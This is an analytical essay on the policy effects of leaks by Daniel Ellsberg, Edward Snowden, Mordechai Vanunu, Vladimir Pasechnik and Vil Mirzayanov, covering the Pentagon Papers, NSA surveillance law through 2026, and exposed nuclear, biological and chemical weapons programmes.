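In 1967 McNamara commissioned a secret history of American decisions in Vietnam. Ellsberg, who had spent two years there for the government, wrote part of it and later read the whole study. The study, which the press named the Pentagon Papers, ran to 47 volumes and about 7,000 pages. It showed that four presidents had misled the public about the war. In 1964, for example, while Lyndon Johnson campaigned as the candidate of restraint, his officials were planning to bomb North Vietnam. A Pentagon memo of March 1965 listed the American aims as 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat and only 10 per cent to give the South Vietnamese a better life.

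Ellsberg began copying the study in October 1969 with a former RAND colleague, Anthony Russo. Ellsberg thought President Richard Nixon was about to repeat his predecessors' mistakes. He wanted a senator to publish the papers, since the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say in Congress. William Fulbright, who chaired the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, took copies but would not release them without the Pentagon's permission, which it refused. George McGovern also turned Ellsberg down. After more than a year of trying legislators, Ellsberg let Neil Sheehan of The New York Times see the study in March 1971. He held back four volumes on diplomatic negotiations, in case their release disrupted peace talks.

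The Times began publishing on 13 June 1971. Two days later the government obtained a court order to stop it, and when the Washington Post and other newspapers began publishing the material, the government took them to court too. On 30 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the government had not met the heavy burden of justifying a restraint on publication in advance. The ruling placed a lasting limit on the government's power to censor the press, but it did not concern the war. Nor did it protect Ellsberg from prosecution, and some justices in the majority noted that the government could still prosecute people for leaking or publishing secrets.

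Ellsberg faced twelve charges of espionage, theft and conspiracy, and up to 115 years in prison. On 11 May 1973, Judge Matthew Byrne dismissed all the charges against him and his co-defendant, Russo, after learning that men working for the White House had burgled the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist, and that the government had recorded Ellsberg on a wiretap and then lost the records. During the trial, a senior Nixon aide had also approached Byrne about becoming director of the FBI. The dismissal barred a second trial, so no jury ever decided whether the leak was a crime.

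Ellsberg could not have foreseen this escape. Economists knew him for a 1961 paper showing that people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown ones. In *Daniel Ellsberg*, Venkatesh applies the paper to the leak. Ellsberg was certain to lose his career and very likely to go to prison, but nobody could calculate the chance that he would shorten the war. Someone who dislikes unknown odds would probably have kept quiet. Venkatesh thinks Ellsberg was right to act anyway, because millions of lives were at stake. If most people share the preference Ellsberg described, it may discourage warnings about the dangers that are hardest to quantify.

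### Did the leak shorten the war?

The United States was already withdrawing from Vietnam when the Pentagon Papers were published in June 1971. American troop numbers in South Vietnam peaked at about 543,000 in April 1969, before Ellsberg began copying the papers, and had fallen to about 335,000 by the end of 1970. In April 1971 Nixon announced that they would reach 184,000 by December, and he kept roughly to that schedule. Most Americans had also turned against the war before publication. A Gallup poll in May 1971 found that 61 per cent thought it a mistake.

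The strongest sign of a direct effect is a Senate vote on 22 June, nine days after the first article, for withdrawal within nine months if North Vietnam released its American prisoners. House and Senate negotiators then removed the deadline. Nixon sharply escalated the bombing of North Vietnam in 1972, and it is hard to see any influence of the papers in that decision.

The leak also contributed indirectly to Nixon's resignation. Nixon had little to fear from a study that ended in 1968, before he took office, but he worried that Ellsberg might have documents about his administration's war plans. In July 1971 his aides set up a White House unit, nicknamed the Plumbers, to stop leaks. Two of its members, Howard Hunt and Gordon Liddy, organised a burglary of the office of Ellsberg's psychiatrist that September to find material to discredit him. In June 1972 they ran the break-in at the Democratic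 Party's offices in the Watergate building. Nixon helped cover up their involvement, partly because an investigation could expose the earlier burglary, and resigned in August 1974.

Venkatesh places the American withdrawal after Nixon's resignation, but the last combat troops had left in March 1973, so Watergate can have affected only what came next. That summer Congress banned further American military action in Indochina, and Nixon, weakened by the scandal, accepted the ban. He might otherwise have resumed bombing when North Vietnam broke the peace agreement. Ellsberg believed this, and it is plausible, but Congress and the public were so tired of the war that even a stronger president might have been unable to resume the bombing. Even if Ellsberg was right, the leak affected the war through the crimes the White House committed in response, and very little through what the documents revealed.

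### The nuclear documents

Ellsberg had also copied thousands of pages on nuclear war planning, and he thought they were more important than the Vietnam study. He meant to release them after the trial, so that they would not distract from the war. In the meantime he gave them to his brother Harry, who hid them first in a compost heap and then in a hillside rubbish dump north of New York City. A tropical storm in August 1971 washed away part of the hillside, and the brothers never found the papers.

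He therefore had to write *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) from memory, his notes and documents that had since been declassified. The book made the casualty graph widely known. It also described how Dwight Eisenhower had secretly let some military commanders use nuclear weapons on their own authority if they lost contact with Washington, an arrangement Kennedy and Johnson kept. Declassified records confirm the delegation, but Ellsberg is the main source for the story of the graph. The book led to no change in nuclear policy, and most of the plans he described were more than fifty years old by then.

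A few secret documents had survived. In 2021 Ellsberg drew attention to one of them, the full text of a 1966 study of the 1958 Taiwan crisis. The government had released the study only with cuts. The missing passages showed that American military leaders had pressed for permission to use nuclear weapons on mainland China if Chinese forces attacked Taiwan's outlying islands, even though they expected the Soviet Union to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Ellsberg, then 90, said he would welcome a prosecution so that he could challenge the Espionage Act in court. The Justice Department did not charge him, and he died in June 2023.

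### The telephone records programme

Snowden was 29 and worked in Hawaii for Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm with NSA contracts. He gave documents to the journalists Glenn Greenwald, Laura Poitras and Barton Gellman. The Guardian published the first article on 5 June 2013. It reproduced a secret court order that required part of the telephone company Verizon to hand over daily records of all its customers' calls.

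The order relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress had passed after the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. The section allowed the FBI to obtain business records that were relevant to an investigation. *Statement of David Medine* (Medine, 2014) described how the NSA used it. Medine chaired the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency with access to the secret files. The NSA collected nearly all the call records that certain companies produced and kept them for five years. The records showed the phone numbers involved and the time and length of each call, but not what anyone said.

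To search the database, an analyst had to start from a phone number that one of 22 designated officials had linked to terrorism on "reasonable, articulable suspicion". The search returned that number's contacts, their contacts, and the contacts of those contacts. If each number had 100 contacts with no overlap, one search would return about a million numbers. From 2012 the NSA could run these searches automatically and put all the results in a second database, which analysts could search without showing suspicion again.

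The programme began in 2001 without a court order, and judges on the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court first approved it under Section 215 in 2006. They heard only from the government, and no judge wrote an opinion explaining the legal reasoning until August 2013, after the leak. Most people had no reason to suspect the programme existed. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who knew about it, had asked James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, or at least "not wittingly", and later apologised for the answer.

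The board concluded in January 2014 that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, because the records had no connection to a particular investigation when the NSA collected them and the law mentioned the FBI rather than the NSA. Medine said the board had not found "a single instance" in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation into a threat to the United States. In seven years the programme had arguably helped identify one unknown suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway. The board found no sign that officials had deliberately misused the records, but it worried that a later government could use them to harass or blackmail people.

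Two of the five members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. Brand argued that the government could not judge such a tool only by the plots it had already stopped, because its value might lie in a future emergency. This is a reasonable argument for a precaution that has few drawbacks, but the same argument could be made for almost any database.

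### What the USA FREEDOM Act ended

In December 2013 a federal judge in Washington found the programme probably unconstitutional, and eleven days later another in New York upheld it. In May 2015 an appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 did not authorise the programme, for much the same reason as the board. The Washington ruling was later overturned because the plaintiffs had not shown that the NSA held their own records. In 2020 another appeals court decided that the programme had been illegal, in the case of Basaaly Moalin, the one suspect it had helped to identify. The court upheld his conviction for sending money to a Somali terrorist group because the telephone records had not tainted the evidence.

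In July 2013 the House of Representatives rejected an amendment to stop the programme by 217 votes to 205. President Barack Obama called for an end to it in its existing form the following January. Section 215 expired on 1 June 2015, and the USA FREEDOM Act, which Obama signed the next day, renewed it but gave the NSA until the end of November to stop bulk collection. After that, the telephone companies kept the records, and the government needed a court order to get them. Each order had to be based on a specific number or other search term and could cover records up to two rounds of contacts away. The Act also required the surveillance court to appoint outside lawyers to argue against the government in important new cases, unless the judges saw a reason not to, and the government to publish the court's significant opinions with secrets removed.

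Under the replacement system, the NSA still received more than 500 million call records in 2017, many of them duplicates. In 2018 it had to delete records because the companies had sent some it was not entitled to have. It stopped using the system early in 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020. The oversight board found that the system had cost about $100 million and produced one significant investigation. This supports the board's earlier view that the telephone records had little value against terrorism.

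The Act did not change the NSA's surveillance abroad under a presidential order, or Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which was the subject of the second big story in The Guardian and the Washington Post.

### Section 702, from PRISM to the lapse of 2026

On 6 June 2013 the two newspapers revealed PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, messages and files from companies including Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Apple. The first reports said the agency had direct access to the companies' servers. The companies denied this, and later evidence supports them. They handed over communications from particular accounts when the government legally required it. Snowden's documents were genuine, but the journalists had misunderstood how the programme worked.

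Section 702, which Congress created in 2008, allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a court order for each target. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that the surveillance court instead approves general procedures for up to a year at a time. The agencies also collect messages between these foreigners and Americans, and the FBI can search for an American's messages without a warrant. In 2025 there were an estimated 349,823 targets, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

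Congress renewed Section 702 in 2012, 2018 and 2024. In April 2024, a House amendment to require a warrant to search for Americans' messages failed on a 212–212 tie, though Congress did write limits on FBI searches into law that year. The FBI counted 119,383 of these searches in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025. The 2025 figure may be too low. In March 2026 the surveillance court objected to filters that let analysts reach Americans' communications without the approvals and records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*, which draws on press reports. If the agencies did not record this filtering as searching, the count omits it. The government missed a legal deadline of 13 September to publish the opinion or a summary, and two senators accused it of hiding serious abuses.

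The 2024 renewal of Section 702 was for two years. In April 2026, Republicans who wanted more privacy protection helped defeat five-year and 18-month extensions. KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026) reports that Congress settled for another 45 days. Democrats withdrew their support after President Donald Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official loyal to him, as acting director of national intelligence. On 11 June the House rejected another short extension by 218 votes to 198, and Section 702 expired the next day.

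Collection has continued anyway because the law keeps existing court orders in force until they expire, and the current one lasts until 17 March 2027. After that, the government would generally have to show a judge probable cause that each target was a foreign power or its agent. Sledge (2026) reported in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* that in November 2026 the leading Democrats on both intelligence committees were trying to renew Section 702 before the new Congress took office. Senator Mark Warner said the renewal would have to go into a larger bill, and one possibility was the annual defence bill, which negotiators had not finished. Civil liberties groups objected that this would deny members a separate vote on requiring a warrant.

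Snowden deserves only limited credit for the lapse of Section 702. His documents made the provision famous, but KIOS notes that some members of both parties have sought reforms for almost two decades, so they started before the leak. The dispute over Pulte better explains why the lapse happened when it did.

### Harm to security

In 1971 the government's lawyers told the Supreme Court that publishing the Pentagon Papers would gravely damage national security. Erwin Griswold, who had argued the government's case, wrote in 1989 that he had seen no trace of such damage. His admission is a reason for caution about similar claims, but Snowden's documents described systems still in use, whereas the Pentagon Papers were a history. Snowden's documents also included methods for spying on foreign governments, which many opponents of the collection of American telephone records would have wanted to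 keep secret.

Officials said that terrorist groups changed how they communicated after reading about the NSA's methods. The House intelligence committee reported in 2016 that Snowden had taken 1.5 million documents, most of them unrelated to Americans' privacy. His defenders reply that he asked journalists to select what the public needed to know, and that the journalists published only a small part of the material. They also point out that the government's damage assessments counted everything he might have copied, whether or not an adversary ever saw it. The journalists' restraint limited the harm from publication, but neither Snowden nor the newspapers could guarantee the safety of a collection that size. The detailed evidence of harm remains secret, so outsiders cannot determine how serious the harm was.

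Some of the changes that hurt the NSA also improved privacy. Clapper said in 2016 that Snowden had sped up the spread of commercial encryption by seven years. Companies named in the PRISM documents encrypted more of their traffic, partly to reassure their customers. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send personal data to the United States. The case began with a complaint about Facebook by an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, who relied on Snowden's disclosures. The spread of encryption and the court ruling were both clear policy effects, and neither required an act of Congress.

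The official case for Section 702 is much stronger than it was for the telephone records. The oversight board concluded in July 2014 that the programme was valuable and its core lawful. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on it, according to Michigan Public (2026). Military leaders quoted in the Senate Republican Leader's *Senate Democrats Must Not Let FISA Section 702 Lapse* (2026) warned that losing it would increase the risk to American forces. The 60 per cent figure doesn't show how much of that information the agencies could have found in other ways.

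It also has little bearing on the warrant dispute, since a warrant rule would apply to searches for Americans and would not affect collection from foreigners. Stewart Baker, a former NSA lawyer, makes the more relevant objection that officials should not need a second permission to look at messages the government has already lawfully collected. Wyden and his allies answer that the first permission concerned a foreigner, and that nobody has shown a judge any reason to read the American's side of the conversation.

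### Why the Espionage Act ignores motive

Federal prosecutors charged Snowden in June 2013 with theft and two offences under the Espionage Act of 1917. The State Department revoked his passport while he was in Hong Kong, and he got no further than Moscow, where he has lived since. Russia made him a citizen in 2022. He has said he would return for a trial if he could tell the jury why he leaked the documents, but the law would almost certainly bar that testimony.

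Congress wrote the Espionage Act during the First World War with spies in mind, but its wording covers anyone who wilfully gives defence information to a person not entitled to receive it. For most kinds of information, prosecutors have to show that the defendant had reason to believe it could injure the United States or help a foreign country, but not that the defendant wanted either result. A separate section on communications intelligence, under which Snowden was also charged, does not require a reason to expect injury. Motive therefore does not affect guilt, and judges generally keep evidence about it from the jury. When Ellsberg's lawyer asked him in court why he had copied the papers, the prosecutor objected and the judge stopped him from answering.

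An appeals court confirmed in 1988 that the Espionage Act applies to leaks to the press. It upheld the conviction of Samuel Morison, a Navy analyst who had sent a magazine satellite photographs of a Soviet aircraft carrier under construction. Morison said he wanted to alert the public to Soviet naval strength.

The government argues that several million people hold security clearances, and none of them can see all the consequences of a disclosure. If each could release secrets and later ask a jury to approve, some would be wrong, and the damage would be done before the jury ruled. A trial about the public interest could also force prosecutors to reveal more secrets to prove the harm. Employees can instead report concerns to an inspector general or to the congressional intelligence committees.

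Official channels work better for reporting breaches of the rules than for challenging a programme the rules allow. The surveillance court had approved the collection of telephone records, and the intelligence committees had been told about it, so Snowden would have been reporting it to people who already knew. Protection for contractors who complained was also weak in 2013. A narrower defence is possible, like the one Canada's secrecy law has had since 2001. It generally requires the person to have tried official channels first, then weighs the public interest in the disclosure against the harm. Snowden might well have failed such a test because he took so many files unrelated to domestic surveillance, but a court could have considered the telephone records separately.

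### Why Congress acted on one leak

Snowden exposed a programme that was still running and rested on a single section of a law with an expiry date. Members of Congress who disliked it could let it expire, without needing a majority to repeal it. Telephone companies already kept records for billing, which offered an alternative. By September 2014 even Clapper had endorsed a version of the reform, from which the NSA would lose little if the board was right about the programme's value.

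The earlier history of Section 215 is unusually good evidence that the leak mattered. When the section came up for renewal in 2011, Wyden warned the Senate that Americans would be angry if they learned how the government interpreted it. He could not explain further without revealing secrets, and Congress extended the section for four years. In 2015 Congress faced a similar deadline for the same section, but the public knew about the programme. The oversight board and the courts also did their public work on the programme after the leak, so their influence was partly due to Snowden.

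The Pentagon Papers gave Congress much less to act on. They described decisions by previous presidents, and Congress had already repealed the most obvious law to target, the Gulf of Tonkin Resolution, in January 1971, five months before the papers appeared. Congress had passed that resolution in 1964, after Johnson misled it about an attack on American ships, and Johnson used it as his authority for the war. After the repeal, Nixon carried on fighting under his powers as commander-in-chief. The War Powers Resolution of 1973 limits how long a president can fight without approval from Congress, but members had started work on it in 1970, after the invasion of Cambodia.

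Snowden's documents revealed surveillance under Section 702 as well as the collection of telephone records. Both legal authorities had expiry dates, yet Congress renewed Section 702 twice after the leak without adding a warrant requirement. The agencies could show that it produced useful intelligence, and the law let them target only foreigners abroad, who could not vote.

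## Vanunu, Pasechnik and Mirzayanov: insiders who exposed secret weapons programmes

Snowden's documents concerned a law that Congress could let expire, but an insider who exposes a secret weapons programme may have no legislature able to respond, and may depend on foreign governments to act. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, gave a British newspaper photographs of a nuclear weapons plant. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet scientist, defected to Britain and described a hidden germ-weapons programme. In 1991 and 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, wrote in Moscow newspapers about a new family of nerve agents. All three were right about the main facts, but their disclosures had very different results.

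### Vanunu's photographs of Dimona

Vanunu worked from 1976 to 1985 at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona, in the Negev desert. An underground plant there, Machon 2, extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel and made bomb components. American inspectors had visited Dimona in the 1960s but had not found the plant. In September 1985, shortly before he lost his job in a round of cuts, Vanunu smuggled in a camera and took about sixty photographs on two consecutive nights. He left Israel in January 1986 and eventually took the pictures to London.

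Reporters from The Sunday Times questioned Vanunu for four weeks. The newspaper's *Revealed* (1986) describes how they also asked Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory, to interview Vanunu and look for scientific flaws in his story. Barnaby found none, and Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, was equally convinced after studying the photographs and a transcript. The scientists calculated that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the earlier estimates.

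Few people had believed that Israel had no bomb, and MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986) cites a poll in which only 4 per cent of respondents did. Vanunu's disclosure was new because it revealed the size and sophistication of the arsenal, and because the evidence came from a named person who had worked on it.

Vanunu's technical details have held up better than the estimate of warheads. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin (2021), in *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020*, simulated the reactor and compared the results with his testimony. The Sunday Times had reported that Dimona made 40 kg of plutonium a year, which matches Vanunu's count of the metal buttons that the plant cast each week. But he had also noted how much liquid flowed through the extraction line. At the standard rate, 20.9 litres passed through every hour, each containing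 about 0.175 grams of plutonium, and the plant ran day and night for about 242 days a year:

0.175 × 20.9 × 24 × 242 ≈ 21,200 grams, or about 21 kg a year

Vanunu sometimes saw faster flows, but Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin think the lower figure is more likely, because 40 kg would have required an impractically powerful reactor. Some of the buttons may have contained old plutonium that Israel was recycling into new weapons. The pair's production figures total about 390 kg of plutonium by the end of 1986, enough for roughly 80 weapons at 5 kg each. The newspaper's low estimate of 100 weapons was therefore close to what was possible, but its estimate of 200 was probably far too high.

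Vanunu was already a prisoner when the article appeared on 5 October 1986. An Israeli agent posing as an American tourist had persuaded him to fly with her from London to Rome on 30 September, where her colleagues drugged him and shipped him to Israel. The Israeli government refused for weeks to say whether it was holding him. In December he wrote on his palm that he had been hijacked in Rome and pressed it against the window of a police van so that photographers could read it. A court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years for treason and espionage. He spent about 11 of those years in isolation. Since his release in 2004, the government has barred him from leaving the country and restricted his contact with foreigners.

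### The American understanding of 1969

Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons. Its leaders say only that Israel will not be the first country to "introduce" them to the Middle East, and leave the meaning of that word vague. The policy depends on an understanding that President Richard Nixon and Golda Meir, Israel's prime minister, reached privately in September 1969. According to a summary of declassified papers by JTA, a Jewish news agency, the United States would not press Israel to give up the bomb, and Israel would not reveal its capability by testing a weapon or deploying missiles. No single document records the deal, according to The Washington Times (2009), so historians have had to reconstruct it from memoranda.

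Nixon's senior advisers had recommended trying to restrain Israel. The United States could have threatened to cancel a sale of fighter jets, but this would have been politically disastrous at home, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Nixon White House opposed Israeli nuclear efforts*. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that the minimum American aim might be to keep an Israeli bomb from becoming an established international fact. An open declaration of the bomb could have led Arab governments to seek their own bombs or more Soviet protection. It could also have given other countries a reason to reject the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had not yet come into force.

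By 1986, American officials had accepted an undeclared Israeli bomb for 17 years. The deal required Israel not to announce its weapons, and it did not depend on how much plutonium Dimona was making. Vanunu could tell the Americans that amount, but an article based on a technician's account was not an announcement by Israel. Arab governments wanted Israel to disarm but could not force it to.

The United States has urged Israel to stop producing plutonium at Dimona, but Israel has not agreed, according to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Plutonium Production*. In February 2000 Israel's parliament held its first open debate on nuclear weapons, which lasted less than an hour and changed nothing. Later that year satellite photographs of Dimona went on public sale, and the Associated Press (2000) noted that Israel had still not admitted making weapons there.

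The disclosure may even have helped Israel by informing Arab governments about the arsenal without an official admission. Some people suspected at the time that Israeli intelligence had arranged it for that reason, but Vanunu's long and harsh imprisonment makes this hard to believe.

### Pasechnik and Biopreparat

Pasechnik directed the Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad. He defected in the autumn of 1989 during a business trip to Paris, and British intelligence officers took him to Britain. His institute was part of Biopreparat, an organisation that the Soviet government set up in 1973, supposedly to make medicines and vaccines. Pasechnik revealed that Biopreparat's real purpose was to develop biological weapons, and that his own institute had worked on plague.

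This clearly breached the Biological Weapons Convention, which had come into force in 1975. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain were the treaty's depositaries, the governments formally responsible for it. The convention provided for no inspectors, so cheating was easy.

Western governments had suspected for years that the Soviet Union was making biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. By the mid-1980s American and British agencies had collected much more evidence, but a factory for growing bacteria looks much the same whether it makes vaccines or weapons. Pasechnik could explain what particular buildings and machines were for, which persuaded political leaders to address the issue.

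### Private protests and site visits

In 1990 President George H. W. Bush and British prime minister Margaret Thatcher confronted Mikhail Gorbachev with the evidence but did not make it public. They were negotiating with him over German reunification and cuts in armed forces, and a scandal could have strengthened his opponents in Moscow. Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit Biopreparat's institutes. The two sides then spent months arguing about the terms, which gave Soviet officials time to clean up and prepare cover stories.

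In January 1991 the experts visited four institutes that Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials cited quarantine rules to keep the experts out of the plague laboratories and the chambers for testing clouds of germs. At Koltsovo in Siberia, technical staff admitted they were working on smallpox, but their superiors then contradicted them. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts claimed some milling machines were for grinding salt. The experts found no finished weapons, but they saw much that their hosts could not credibly explain.

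A Soviet team visited four American sites that December. At Pine Bluff in Arkansas it saw derelict equipment from the germ-weapons programme that Nixon had ended in 1969, and claimed that the United States was keeping this equipment in reserve.

Boris Yeltsin was more open than Gorbachev. As president of the new Russian state, he admitted to Bush early in 1992 that the programme had existed, and he banned it by decree in April. The next month he told a newspaper that the military had been responsible for the deaths in Sverdlovsk. But new information from defectors suggested that work was continuing at Pasechnik's former institute, and in August the American and British governments protested again.

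The three governments announced the trilateral agreement on 14 September 1992. Russia declared that it had stopped its offensive research and agreed to visits to any non-military biological site at any time, with some protection for commercial secrets. The agreement also set up working groups on subjects such as converting weapons plants to civilian work and exchanging information about past programmes. Most of these plans came to nothing, because disputes over access to military sites soon took up the governments' attention.

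### How the trilateral agreement collapsed

The Russian inquiry that Yeltsin ordered into Pasechnik's old institute met in November 1992. The American and British observers asked the questions while the Russian investigators watched, and the inquiry concluded that the institute was doing nothing wrong. In 1993 and 1994 Western teams visited three new sites and returned to Obolensk. At all three new sites they found signs that activity had continued after 1975, including large production lines in reinforced buildings and space for filling weapons. Russian officials defined each site by its legal ownership, so the visitors could not fully explore neighbouring plants on the same land.

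Russia insisted on return visits. Its inspectors chose two sites owned by Pfizer, an American drug company, which was so worried about its trade secrets that it agreed only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened. Pasechnik's disclosure had shown why the Biological Weapons Convention needed inspectors, but the visits that followed angered American drug companies and made them less willing to accept inspections. Their lasting anger contributed to the American decision in 2001 to reject a draft inspection system for the treaty.

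Russia never gave a full account of its past programme or let foreign inspectors into its military laboratories. By the mid-1990s American officials thought they were more likely to resolve other disputes with Russia. The process ended with a letter from Russia's foreign minister in April 1996, which the Americans did not answer.

The disclosure still clearly affected policy. It led to the first visits and contributed to Yeltsin's admission, and Biopreparat dismantled some of its equipment at Obolensk. Two other plants switched to different work, although Russia's economic crisis might have forced some of these changes anyway. Pasechnik lived in Britain until his death in 2001. He lost his career and country, but he avoided prison because he spoke only once he was out of Soviet reach.

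### Alibek's larger claims

Kanatjan Alibekov, a deputy director of Biopreparat, moved to the United States in 1992 and changed his name to Ken Alibek. He had been on the Soviet side during the January 1991 visits and confirmed that officials had deceived the visitors. He had seen much more of Biopreparat than Pasechnik, who ran a single institute. In his 1999 memoir, *Biohazard*, he described a programme with tens of thousands of employees and plans to load smallpox onto long-range missiles.

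The site visits and the accounts of other former participants support the general picture of a huge illegal programme. Some of Alibek's particular claims are more doubtful. He suggested that Soviet scientists had combined smallpox with genes from other viruses, including Ebola, but many scientists were sceptical and nobody has produced independent evidence of such a hybrid. He also knew less directly about the defence ministry's own laboratories than about Biopreparat, and outsiders cannot check his claims about those laboratories because Russia never opened them. In the United States he earned money from biodefence research, so he had a financial interest in people taking the threat seriously, though this does not show that he exaggerated.

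### Mirzayanov's article and arrest

Mirzayanov worked at the Moscow institute that developed the Soviet Union's chemical weapons. His job was to detect traces of secret chemicals escaping into the air and water, so he had to know what his colleagues were making. They had developed nerve agents called Novichok, or "newcomer", under a programme codenamed Foliant. Nerve agents block an enzyme that the nervous system needs, and victims can quickly stop breathing. Some Novichok weapons were binary, meaning they produced the poison by mixing two less dangerous chemicals.

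The research continued while Soviet and then Russian diplomats negotiated a worldwide ban on chemical weapons. In Arab News' *The scientist who leaked Russia's Novichok 'conspiracy'*, Mirzayanov says he felt he was part of "a conspiracy against the future convention on chemical weapons". His first article, published in October 1991, attracted little notice outside the institute, which then dismissed him. In September 1992 he and another scientist, Lev Fyodorov, published a more detailed article in Moscow News, less than two weeks after negotiators in Geneva had agreed the text of the ban.

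According to The Independent, the research Mirzayanov exposed broke pledges by Gorbachev and Yeltsin, but no treaty yet prohibited it. Mirzayanov denied revealing any chemical formulas.

Security officers arrested Mirzayanov on 22 October 1992 and held him for 11 days. Chemical weapons were not on the official list of state secrets when he wrote the article, but the prime minister, Viktor Chernomyrdin, added them retroactively in March 1993. When a closed trial began in January 1994, Mirzayanov refused to take part and went back to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 11 March.

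The American ambassador had publicly criticised the case, and the US State Department had asked for international observers at the trial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Trial of Scientist Raises Doubts About Russian Freedoms*. Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan also took up Mirzayanov's cause. His *Russia's Secret Nerve Gas* (1994) reprinted an article by the writer David Wise, who thought Western pressure was largely responsible for the decision. The Los Angeles Times' *Chemical Arms Whistle-Blower Cleared* (1994) describes the case as an irritant in relations with the United States. But the prosecution was weak in any event, because Russia's new constitution barred punishing anyone under a secret law.

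The case embarrassed Russia again in 2018, when its foreign ministry said that Novichok had never existed. Proekt, a Russian investigative outlet, pointed out that the state had once prosecuted Mirzayanov for revealing it.

### Why the treaty did not list Novichok until 2020

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and came into force in 1997. Its general-purpose criterion bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, so Novichok weapons were illegal from the start. The convention also lists chemicals that governments must declare and open to inspection. No Novichok agent was on Schedule 1, the list with the strictest rules.

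Mirzayanov blamed this on Russian secrecy, but he had described the programme publicly before any country signed. Costanzi and Koblentz (2020) write in *Updating the CWC* that Western governments knew about the agents by the 1990s but chose not to raise them in the negotiations, both to protect their intelligence sources and because they feared that publicity would encourage other countries to make the agents. That fear was reasonable, because an entry in the schedules has to identify the chemical. But because the agents were left out, Russia did not have to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals, and international inspectors had little information about them.

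Western governments stayed quiet even after Mirzayanov published chemical structures of Novichok agents in his memoir, *State Secrets*. In a leaked cable, the US State Department (2009) told its diplomats to avoid "any substantive discussion" of the book at a meeting on export controls. The scientific advisers of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), considered the agents in 2011. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, Kelle (2022) explains that the advisers could not confirm anything because published structures contradicted one another and there was no verifiable data on toxicity or treatment.

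On 4 March 2018 a Novichok agent poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. Both survived. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that July after spraying herself from a discarded perfume bottle that contained the poison. Britain accused Russia, which denied responsibility, and Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. The attack also led to the first change in the convention's schedules:

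| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2018 | The United States, Canada and the Netherlands propose adding two families of Novichok agents |
| 30 November 2018 | Russia submits its own list of five items |
| 14 January 2019 | The OPCW's executive council recommends the Western proposal |
| 25 February 2019 | The council rejects the Russian proposal |
| 9 April 2019 | Russia objects to the Western proposal, so the full conference of member states has to decide |
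| 27 November 2019 | The conference adopts the Western proposal and a shorter Russian one by consensus |
| 7 June 2020 | The changes come into force |

Kelle gives the last date as 20 June, but the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) gives 7 June. The shorter Russian list covered one more Novichok agent and two families of an unrelated poison that the United States had studied during the Cold War.

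Mirzayanov had described both families in the Western proposal, so his book probably influenced its wording. It did not cause the decision to change the schedules, which came more than 25 years after his first article and soon after the Salisbury poisoning. Governments also had their own intelligence and samples from Salisbury, and would probably have made the change without him. He was right that the agents existed, although Costanzi and Koblentz note that recent computer studies contradict the very high toxicity he reported.

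The new schedules still omit another family of agents that Mirzayanov described. In August 2020, two months after the changes came into force, a related but unlisted agent poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The general-purpose criterion banned its use anyway, but no list can include every variant that a chemist might make.

### Leverage and the will to use it

These disclosures had very different results, which the quality of the evidence cannot explain. Vanunu changed no government's policy, even though he had photographs and two leading physicists had endorsed his evidence. Pasechnik relied mainly on memory, but his disclosures got foreign inspectors into secret Soviet institutes.

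A better explanation is that a disclosure works when a government with leverage over the country concerned wants to act on it. The best support comes from Pasechnik's case, because the results changed while the insider and the facts stayed the same. American and British leaders pressed Moscow hard from 1990 to 1992, when it needed Western money and goodwill, and they gained visits and an admission, but they gained much less once they had other priorities. In Mirzayanov's case, the United States objected to his prosecution, which required little sacrifice, but stayed quiet about the chemicals he had exposed.

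This argument risks being circular, because it is easy to infer after a failure that nobody really wanted to act. Leverage and will are also hard to separate. Nixon could have cancelled the sale of jets to Israel, but a threat gives a president little leverage if carrying it out would do him too much harm. Vanunu's case at least allows a fair test. The papers from 1969 show that the United States had decided to accept an undeclared Israeli bomb long before he took his photographs, so someone who had read those papers could have predicted the American response.

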